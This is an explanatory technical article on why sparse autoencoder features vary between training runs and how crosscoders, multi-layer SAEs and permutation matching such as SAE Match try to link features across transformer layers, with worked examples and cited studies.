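# Cross-layer consistency as a constraint on dictionary features: crosscoders and feature matching

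## Why are the directions found by a sparse autoencoder partly arbitrary?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its main tools is sparse dictionary learning, which rewrites the long lists of numbers inside a network as sums of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as French text or legal citations. The most common version is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Two SAEs trained on the same network with the same data can learn noticeably different directions. Several groups have responded by also requiring the directions to persist, or change in an orderly way, from one layer of the network to the next. To judge whether this helps, we need to know what is arbitrary about an SAE and why.

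### From activations to latents

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. The network is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already there, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, the residual stream has 768 dimensions.

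A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a passage being about tennis. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and that the vector's component along that direction grows with the strength of the feature. But a language model seems to represent far more properties than the residual stream's 768 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed an explanation that much later work builds on, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This is called superposition, and it works because only a few features are active at once.

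Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the vector onto the first direction returns 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. This error is tolerable when few features are active together, and high-dimensional spaces have much more room because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A recent survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each of them back to a given accuracy.

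An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a code z, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Papers often call latents "features" too, which is confusing, because whether a given latent corresponds to a feature of the model is exactly what is in doubt. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

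loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is the total amount of activation multiplied by a coefficient λ that the analyst picks. The TopK SAE, now very common, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token, with k often around 64.

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and a dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder computes the activation's projection onto each direction. For the activation (3.1, 3.9), the projections are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the third latent and reconstructs the activation as 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of about 0.02. The first two latents together would reconstruct it exactly, but both would have to be active. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 also favors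 the third latent, since the loss is 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52 for that latent alone and 0 + 0.70 = 0.70 for the pair. Reconstruction alone therefore does not determine which latents should be active, so the choice depends on the sparsity rule. Problems arise when the sparsity rule does not determine the choice either, or selects the wrong latents.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one solution. SAEs need a slightly looser definition, because some differences between solutions do not matter. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one dictionary may be latent 4,051 in another. Scale can also vary, since doubling a decoder direction and halving the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, though most training recipes prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. *Position* (Song,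 Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the field should care more about consistency, therefore treats two dictionaries as equivalent when each direction in one is a rescaled copy of a direction in the other, in any order.

Ambiguity is harmful when a different set of directions fits the activations equally well. Suppose a model represents "tree" along a direction f₁ and "sidewalk" along a perpendicular direction f₂, and the two always appear together in the training text with the same strength s. Every activation is then s f₁ + s f₂ = s (f₁ + f₂). Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct this vector perfectly, but so does one merged latent that points halfway between f₁ and f₂. The merged latent also scores better on the SAE's training objective because it uses one active latent instead of two and has a smaller total activation. At s = 3, its activation is 3√2, or about 4.24,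 while the activations of the two correct latents add up to 6.

The tree and sidewalk example comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which calls the merged concept "sidewalktree". The paper separates the two concepts by considering a tree without a sidewalk. To describe it, a dictionary built on "sidewalktree" needs a second latent meaning "no sidewalk", so merging no longer reduces the number of active latents. If the text contains features in enough different combinations, the correct dictionary is unique under suitable mathematical conditions. Variation in the features' strengths alone is not enough. If tree and sidewalk always occur together but in changing proportions, one latent no longer fits, but many pairs of directions in the same plane still do, and counting active latents gives no reason to prefer any of them. *From Approximation to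 Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, states that without further assumptions, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate features that always co-occur.

### Measuring agreement between training runs

Nobody has the true list of a language model's features to check an SAE against, but researchers can train the SAE again from a different random starting point and see whether it learns the same latents.

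The comparison normally uses the cosine between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. For each latent in one run, the analyst finds the most similar latent in the other and counts a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. The fraction of latents with a match is the sharing rate. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is unlikely to arise by chance because unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in hundreds of dimensions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries and found that no pair then reached 0.7. They also checked that matched latents respond to the same text. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

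Under this simple rule, several latents in one run can be matched to the same latent in the other. A stricter procedure pairs the latents one to one using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice the choice of procedure hardly affects the results, but requiring the encoders to match as well as the decoders can greatly reduce the number of matches. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured matches with and without the encoder requirement on the same SAEs. On images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder match, but only 1.7% had an encoder and decoder that both matched the same latent in the other run. On Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with an added penalty on the SAE's weights, the figures were about 50% and 35%.

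Some papers report an average cosine instead of the share of latents that recur. Song and colleagues reached an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The average would be 0.80 if every latent had a partner at 0.80, but also if three quarters had a perfect partner and the rest had one at 0.20, so it doesn't tell us what share recurred. Runs that agree on directions can also still produce different codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) retrained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. The matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but for a given input, only about 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both.

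### What repeated training shows

Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew attention to this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The two runs shared only 30% of their latents for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both figures use the strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree. Many of the unmatched latents had explanations that predicted well when they would fire, so a single run probably misses a good number of interpretable latents. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up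 activation space, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at the same problem one latent at a time. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one run as the reference and measured how often each of its latents had a match in the other 95 runs. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of those runs, but few latents were near that average. Roughly half recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%.

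The difference between 75% and 30% is not evidence that the problem has shrunk, as a side-by-side comparison shows. The last row comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which traces some of the disagreement to a few unusually large activation values.

| Source | Model and site | Latents | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
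| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,000 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder only | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream, k = 64 | 8,192 | decoder only, in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Delisle and Tan | ten models, residual stream | four per dimension | decoder only | 44–68% |

The 30% and 75% sharing rates are hard to compare because they come from different models, sites, dictionary sizes and matching rules. The averaging over 95 runs isn't a problem, since the mean reappearance of a run's latents equals its average sharing rate with the other runs. At least two of the differences push in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less, and Jedryszek and Crook's comparison shows how much the stricter matching rule can lower the rate. The number of active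 latents, k, also matters. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the stable share fell from 64% at k = 64 to 3% at k = 256. A sharing rate therefore applies only to a given training recipe and matching rule.

Still, the arbitrariness is only partial, because some directions recur almost regardless of the analyst's choices. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents.

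Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, those that do not recur across runs, matter less individually. Deleting them barely changed the reconstruction, even when the team deleted four times as many of them as stable ones to make up for their firing less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns, such as words that begin with certain letters. Although their individual directions did not recur, the subspace they spanned did. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one run accounted for most of the unstable set in another. The runs seem to have found the same subspace but divided it into different directions.

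The team built an artificial dataset with known features to test whether this could happen even when the underlying features are perfectly definite. Of 100 feature directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, even though the SAEs recovered the plane itself. Any two non-parallel vectors in a plane span it, so many sets of directions can describe the data there, and different runs find different sets.

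This demonstrates a mechanism, but Gerasimov and colleagues note that it need not explain every unstable latent in a real model. Their caution is warranted because the unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective rank (a soft count of the dimensions they use) of 59% to 65% of the full space, or 450 to 500 dimensions. That is less than the figure of about 80% for stable latents, but far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

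A second possible cause of disagreement between dictionaries is that the loss has many local optima, so training can get stuck in different places even if one dictionary is best. Paulo and Belrose favor this explanation. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) rule out each cause with a separate assumption: that only one dictionary is optimal, and that training finds it. At least in GPT-2, longer training reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it, so short training is not the full explanation. An analyst can't determine from a low sharing rate alone which assumption has failed.

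### Asking for agreement across layers

The idea behind crosscoders and feature matching is that a dictionary should do more than fit one layer well. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so much of what the stream holds at layer 7 should still be there at layer 8. Twenty features that lie in a plane at one layer might spread over more dimensions at the next, and then most of the descriptions that fit the first layer would fail at the second. The GPT-2 experiments offer some support, because the latents with a close match in the next layer were mostly the stable ones, but this is only a correlation. A strong and frequent feature would tend both to survive into the next layer and to be easy to find again, with or without any constraint. A second layer also doesn't help separate the tree from the sidewalk if they rise and fall together there too.

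The proposal can succeed only if the added constraint leaves fewer dictionaries that fit about equally well, and the right one is among them. Repeated training gives evidence only about the first condition. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding the truth. That seems right, because at least one of two incompatible answers must be wrong, though two runs can also agree on a wrong answer.

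Agreement between runs is fairly easy to increase. Gerasimov and colleagues did so by using the older L1 penalty instead of TopK. At nearly the same sparsity, the share of unstable latents dropped from about 10% to 0.3%, but the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explained also dropped, from 89% to 83%. An even easier method is to start every run from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had done this for all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection covering the layers of its Gemma 2 models, and they suspect that this partly explains the reported matches between those layers.

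A dictionary can also be wrong even if every training run reproduces it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) analyzes an SAE with a single latent and two orthogonal features, a parent and a child that appears only when the parent does. The parent occurs alone in 30% of cases and with the child in 10%. Ideally the latent would point along the parent, but the loss has a single minimum between the two features' directions, because mixing in some of the child reduces the average error. At these frequencies, the minimum is about 17 degrees from the parent's direction. Every training run that reaches it learns the same tilted latent, so a sharing rate of 100% would not reveal the tilt.

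## What makes a feature at one layer the same as a feature at another?

Any method that requires features to persist across layers needs a rule for deciding when a feature at one layer is the same as a feature at the next. The rule affects how many features we count. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that carries two features through five layers and combines them into a third feature, which is present in the last three layers. SAEs trained separately on each layer would find 13 features, because they count a feature again at every layer where it appears. Counting each feature only once gives three.

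Researchers use at least four criteria, each built into a different kind of method:

- Same direction. A feature is the same at two layers if the same direction in the residual stream represents it at both. An analyst who fits one dictionary to the activations of every layer adopts this criterion.
- Same inputs. A feature is the same if it is active on the same tokens, whatever its direction. A crosscoder works this way, since it has one code for several layers but gives each latent a separate decoder direction at each of them.
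- Closest weights. The analyst trains a separate SAE on each layer and pairs the latents whose weights are most alike. Permutation matching does this one to one for the whole dictionary.
- Same place in the computation. Two latents correspond if the model computes the later one from the earlier one. Transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, look for such links, and so do penalties on the map between layers. For example, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the code at each layer to predict the code at the next.

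### Two cases on which the criteria disagree

Suppose a feature fires on the same tokens at layers 5 and 6, always with strength 4, but its direction rotates by 60 degrees between the two layers. In the plane containing both directions, the feature's direction is (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0.5, 0.87) at layer 6. The feature therefore contributes (4, 0) to the residual stream at layer 5 and (2, 3.46) at layer 6.

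A dictionary shared by both layers reconstructs this poorly with one latent. If the latent points along (1, 0), it reconstructs layer 5 exactly but leaves a squared error of 12 out of 16 at layer 6. If it points halfway between the two directions, the squared error is 4 at each layer. A dictionary with enough latents will reconstruct both layers more accurately by using one for each, so there are two features by the same-direction criterion. A crosscoder needs only one latent, with activation 4 and a different decoder direction at each layer, so there is one feature by the same-inputs criterion.

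Whether the two features count as the same when compared by their weights depends on a threshold. The cosine between their directions is 0.5, far more than chance would produce. Permutation matching, which gives every latent a partner, would probably pair them. An analyst who then keeps only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 would discard the pair.

The computational criterion depends on what causes the turn. Layer 6 has to add (2, 3.46) − (4, 0) = (−2, 3.46), a vector of length 4, which is as long as the feature's original contribution. If layer 6 computes this update from the layer-5 feature, deleting that feature also removes the update, and the activation at layer 6 falls from 4 to 0. But the update might come from something else present on the same tokens, such as information that attention brings in from an earlier word. The update would then survive the deletion, and the activation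 would only halve, because the update's component along the layer-6 direction is 2. A map trained to predict layer 6 from layer 5 would work equally well in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

In the opposite case, the direction stays the same across layers but the inputs that activate it change. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, found an example in BERT, a language model from 2018. At layer 0, the direction responds to the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 4, its strongest activations all involve the verb, as in leaving a place.

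This is one feature by the same-direction criterion, and also by matching on decoder directions, because the cosine between the directions is 1. A crosscoder can't represent it with one latent, because a latent has a single activation for all layers, and this feature is on at layer 0 but off at layer 4 for a phrase like "left hand". The crosscoder needs one latent for the verb, with decoder directions at both layers, and another for the other senses, with a direction at layer 0 only. If a quarter of the occurrences are verbs and every activation has the same strength, the cosine between the two layers' lists of activations is √¼, or 0.5.

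| Criterion | Same tokens, direction turns 60° | Same direction, different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | two features | one feature |
| Same inputs | one feature | two features |
| Closest weights | one pair, unless the threshold is 0.7 | one pair |
| Same place in the computation | linked if layer 6 computes the turn from the layer-5 feature | linked, but the word's context is also an input |

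More careful training cannot remove these disagreements. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions yet never fire together, or have orthogonal directions yet fire identically, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The proof concerns two SAEs at the same layer, and latents at different layers are even less constrained.

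The same paper defines a third similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. If the rest of the network is linear, this equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the network has transformed them. Two latents can therefore have the same effect on the output even if their original directions are orthogonal, but their similarity is zero if they never fire together. This modestly favors the same-inputs criterion, although latents that fire together can still have different effects if their transformed directions differ.

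### One dictionary for every layer

The same-direction criterion is the oldest. Yun and colleagues reasoned that since each layer only adds to a running sum, one dictionary should be able to describe that sum at every depth. They pooled the word vectors from all 12 layers of BERT and fitted a dictionary by sparse coding. This older method is related to the SAE, but it finds each code by solving a small optimization problem instead of using an encoder.

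Averaging each direction's 1,000 largest activations at each layer gave a smooth curve showing where the direction came into use. Directions for word meanings peaked early and faded slowly, while directions for phrase patterns built up and peaked later. For example, one direction responds to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples at layers 4 and 6 were unit conversions, but 64.5% were at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. By layer 4, a classifier that used only the activation of the "left" direction could tell whether "left" was a verb about as well as a BERT model trained to label parts of speech (F1 scores of 96.5% and 96.3%).

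Yun and colleagues concluded that a strong early feature is carried to the last layer with gradually decaying weight. But they chose the top 1,000 words separately at each layer, so a curve can be smooth even if the direction doesn't stay active for long in any individual word.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, looked at individual tokens. They trained a single TopK SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. A text of 1,000 tokens in a six-layer model gives 6,000 examples, and the SAE activates 32 latents for each, with no information about which layer it came from. The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Reconstruction was comparable to that of single-layer SAEs.

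The team expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To check, they divided each latent's activations on a token by their total across layers and treated the result as a probability distribution over layers. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. If a latent fires only at layer 1 on half of its tokens and only at layer 5 on the other half, the variance is zero for every token but 4 when the tokens are pooled.

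Real latents behaved much like this one. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a latent was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents combined, so most latents were not tied to a particular layer. For a single token, the variance was about 1% to 10% of the latent's pooled variance. The same latent fires at many depths across a corpus, but on any given token it tends to fire at one layer or a few neighboring ones.

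This counts against the simple picture that a feature keeps its direction as the residual stream carries it from layer to layer, but it doesn't show what happens instead. The feature's direction may change, so that a different latent represents it. The TopK rule could also produce the pattern, because a direction can persist while its latent drops out of the top 32 when later layers write larger vectors.

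Lawson and colleagues ran a check that is relevant to the first explanation. If features regularly turned by 60 degrees and picked up a new latent each time, the dictionary would contain many pairs of latents with a cosine near 0.5. They built an artificial dictionary of noisy copies that has such pairs, and the trained dictionaries had far fewer. Either the turns are usually larger than 60 degrees, or much of the change is not a simple turn.

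Another possibility is that each layer uses its own coordinate system. The team tested this with the tuned lens, a learned map for each layer that translates its vectors into the coordinates of the last layer. Latents then spread over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the pooled share fell to between 37% and 41% and the overall pattern remained. The test isn't conclusive, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's predictions, not to align individual features.

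Lawson and colleagues first tried something closer to a crosscoder, joining the vectors from all layers into one vector with a single code. They abandoned it partly because a single code doesn't let an analyst plot a latent's activation layer by layer. They also doubted that the layers should share a code, since attention changes the information at a token's position. Early layers mostly encode the word itself, while later ones may encode more complex properties of its context. This is a serious objection to the same-inputs criterion, at least for layers that are far apart. Kaneko and colleagues instead worry that a shared dictionary will miss abstractions that exist only at particular layers.

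*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, a variant that also uses one dictionary but reads only one layer per token. A small router uses the sum of the vectors from the middle layers to pick a layer, then passes that layer's vector to the shared SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents, RouteSAE produced a 22.5% larger number of interpretable latents than the baseline SAEs and scored 22.3% higher for interpretability. Choosing the layer at random also beat the single-layer SAEs on the interpretability score, so some of the gain comes just from training on several layers. Since RouteSAE never encodes the same token at two layers, it can't show whether a feature persists across layers, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet optimized for finding cross-layer features.

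### Why adjacent layers agree anyway

Suppose now that some method does find agreement between layers 5 and 6. Much of it would be there even if the dictionary were meaningless. Write the residual stream at layer 6 as h₆ = h₅ + u, where u is what the layer adds. If u is half as long as h₅ and perpendicular to it, the cosine between h₅ and h₆ is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89. For any direction d, we also have

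d·h₆ = d·h₅ + d·u

so whatever d reads at layer 5, it reads again at layer 6 with something added. If the additions are unrelated to what was there before and half as large in every direction, the two readings have a correlation of 0.89 for every choice of d. An analyst could draw directions at random and still report that nearly all of them persist. Real updates are less tidy, but Lawson and colleagues did find that neighboring layers have similar vectors, and more so in larger models.

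Copying also extends beyond the next layer. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a linear map plus a constant to predict later-layer activations in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B from earlier ones. The map explained much of the later layer's variance, though less as the gap between layers grew. They argue that SAEs trained separately on each layer waste capacity relearning what the residual stream has carried forward, so they train each later SAE only on the part of the activations that the map fails to predict.

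Looking for agreement in this unpredicted part alone would be too strict, because a feature that persists is predictable from the earlier layer and would be removed along with the copying. A fairer baseline is to run the same comparison on a deliberately poor dictionary, such as one with random directions, and measure how much better the trained dictionary does. Another is to replace the second layer with a copy of the first, as Delisle and Tan did in one control for crosscoder training. Crosscoders trained with different seeds shared 66.8% of latents on two copies of layer 12 and 72.7% on layers 12 and 16.

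Comparisons of weights need their own baseline. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the trained decoder directions of an SAE on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.895 with their best one-to-one matches in the same SAE before training. A match that close can't be chance, and the untrained SAE had learned nothing, so the directions must have stayed near their random starting points. This comparison was between stages of training, not layers, but it supports the suspicion that a shared seed explains some of the matches between Gemma Scope's layers.

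### What could count for or against each criterion

The criteria lead to different conclusions about the same feature, so choosing one means making an assumption about how the model represents information. That assumption may hold for some features and fail for others, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

The same-direction criterion implies that a latent should stay active through several layers on a single token. So far, the evidence is mostly against this. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a feature's direction drifts substantially even across layers where the feature remains strong. Evidence that adding a given direction to the residual stream has the same effect on the output at every layer would support the criterion.

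The same-inputs criterion faces a new form of the tree and sidewalk problem. If a model represented "tree" only at layer 5 and "sidewalk" only at layer 6, a crosscoder could cover both with one latent. If deleting the layer 5 feature left the layer 6 feature unaffected, that would show that the crosscoder had wrongly treated them as one feature.

Features matched by their weights should fire on the same tokens more often than expected from the baselines, which is easy to check. It is less clear whether similar directions also show how the model computes. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied how latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M combine with what the MLP writes at layer 8. They deleted one latent from the MLP's output and measured the change in a residual-stream latent at layer 8. The change was at least two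 standard deviations in 38,125 cases, and in 88.0% of these neither the layer-7 latent nor the MLP latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the affected latent. For Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates, the figure was 53.6%.

Candidates with a high cosine were still more likely to pass the deletion test. In Pythia, 70% passed when the MLP latent and the affected latent had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% overall. One feature can help cause another without being the same feature, so these results don't mean that matching misses 88% of persistent features.

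That last point is also the main difficulty for the computational criterion. Lindsey and colleagues describe a latent in an MLP's output that fires on words indicating uniqueness, and its strongest inputs are latents for particular words of that kind, such as "special". These latents are linked, but nobody would call them one feature. To count linked latents as the same feature, we need a further condition, such as each latent having one dominant source and one dominant successor. Deletion experiments could show how often this holds. Measuring how concentrated the links are in a model trained to have such links is weaker evidence. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their correspondence scores partly overlap with their training objective, and they rely mainly on interventions instead.

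## How does permutation matching pair features between layers?

Comparing weights takes the least compute of any way to link features across layers, because it requires only a trained SAE for each layer, without running any text through the model. The best-known method of this kind is SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024). The method assumes that SAEs at neighboring layers contain many of the same latents in a different order, so finding the right reordering would match each feature to its counterpart in the next layer.

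### From squared error to an assignment problem

Let both SAEs have F latents, with decoder directions a₁, …, a_F at the earlier layer and b₁, …, b_F at the later one. A permutation π gives each earlier latent i exactly one partner π(i), and no two latents share a partner. SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest total squared distance:

minimize Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖²

Each term expands to ‖aᵢ‖² + ‖b_π(i)‖² − 2 aᵢ·b_π(i). Every permutation uses every direction exactly once, so the squared lengths add up to the same total for all of them. Only the dot products depend on π, which gives an equivalent problem:

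maximize Σᵢ aᵢ·b_π(i)

This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs when we know how well each worker would do each job. With 16,384 latents there are far too many permutations to check, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of F. The full version of SAE Match also includes the encoder weights and the biases in the squared distance.

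With three latents per layer we can solve the problem by hand. Suppose the earlier layer has latents for tennis, French text and Spanish text, and the later layer has latents for French text, Latin phrases and tennis. The Spanish latent has no true partner, and the Latin latent is new. All directions have length one, so the dot products are cosines:

| | French (later) | Latin (later) | Tennis (later) |
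|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis (earlier) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| French (earlier) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spanish (earlier) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The six possible pairings have total cosine similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8. The best one pairs tennis with tennis and French with French, which leaves Spanish with Latin at a cosine of 0.1. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, so the three pairs contribute 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 to the total error. Three quarters of that error comes from the Spanish and Latin pair, which are matched only because the method requires every latent to have a partner.

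A latent without a partner can also break up a good pair. If the cosine between Spanish and French were 0.6 and the cosine between French and Latin were 0.5, with the rest of the table unchanged, the correct pairing would still score 1.8. But pairing Spanish with French and French with Latin would score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. The method selects the pairing with the higher total, so a match of 0.8 is lost and two mediocre ones replace it.

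Such break-ups seem to be rare, at least between SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbor rule with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%. Break-ups could be more common between layers because more latents would lack a true partner.

Meaningless pairs like Spanish and Latin are harder to avoid, but an analyst can discard them afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which follows latents through a model's training, accepts a one-to-one match only if its similarity is at least 0.5. Some cutoff is necessary because the assignment alone is not evidence that the paired latents are alike. Ghosh and colleagues point out that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can produce largely the same pairs even when far fewer pairs are closely aligned.

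### Folding the thresholds into the weights

Balagansky and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use the JumpReLU activation function. JumpReLU leaves a latent's input z unchanged if z exceeds a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise, with a separate learned threshold for each latent. In Gemma 2, the residual stream's vectors grow longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them. The decoder vectors have similar lengths at every layer, so comparing them directly ignores this change of scale.

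SAE Match "folds" each latent's threshold θ into its weights. It divides the latent's encoder weights and bias by θ, multiplies its decoder direction by θ, and sets the threshold to 1. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a latent with θ = 5, pre-activation z = 10 and decoder direction d contributes 10d before folding. After folding, its pre-activation is 2, which is above the new threshold of 1, and its decoder vector is 5d, so it still contributes 10d.

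If the pairing uses only the decoders, folding can change it only when thresholds vary between latents in the same layer. Each folded dot product is the cosine multiplied by both thresholds, so latents with high thresholds carry more weight. Raising every threshold at the later layer by 20% would raise all the dot products by 20% and leave the best permutation unchanged. If the objective also includes the encoders, higher thresholds give the decoders more weight.

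The scale matters more when an analyst uses the pairing to carry activations from one layer to the next. Suppose the latent above has a partner with a threshold of 6. Without folding, an activation of 10 adds a vector of length 10 at the later layer. With folding, the activation is 2 and the decoder vector has length 6, so the contribution grows to 12 along with the residual stream. Consistent with this, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* that folding helped translate activations between layers 14 and 15 but had almost no effect on the permutation, except when they included the encoder biases.

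Balagansky and colleagues report that unfolded matching has a higher squared error than folded matching on the folded scale. This is weak evidence for folding, since folded matching picks its permutation to minimize that error. Folding also improved two independent, more informative measures: how often paired latents fired together, and a language model's ratings of whether they have the same meaning.

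### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For the ratings, GPT-4o mini compared the automatically written descriptions of paired latents on Neuronpedia, a public website, and labeled each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment involved about 1,600 comparisons along 100 paths through 16 layers. Pairs with smaller squared distances tended to have more similar descriptions, so the distance carries information about meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the most persistent pairs have similar descriptions, with an average similarity of 0.68 in GPT-2, compared with 0.16 for the comparison group.

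Before layer 10, however, almost no pairs were labeled "same". Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity. The SAEs they used for layers 0 to 4 have between 59 and 141 active latents per token, and the pairing predicted the next layer better when they chose SAEs with more similar counts. But between layers 5 and 10 the count only varies from 68 to 77, so differences in sparsity can't explain why the ratings stay so low there.

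They also suggest that early latents respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. This explanation fits better, because paired latents in early layers still fired together to some extent. Cho and colleagues also found that directions change most between the first two layers. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% of layer-0 latents had no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. The share fell to 51.9% between layers 1 and 2, and below 5% in later layers. A cutoff of 0.3 is lenient, but the pattern suggests that poor descriptions explain part of the problem between layers 2 and 10.

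Most of the information useful for matching features was in the decoder weights. Between layers 19 and 20, matching on decoder weights alone worked about as well as matching on both decoder and encoder weights, while matching on encoder weights alone did much worse. This is consistent with training runs agreeing less on features when the encoders must match too.

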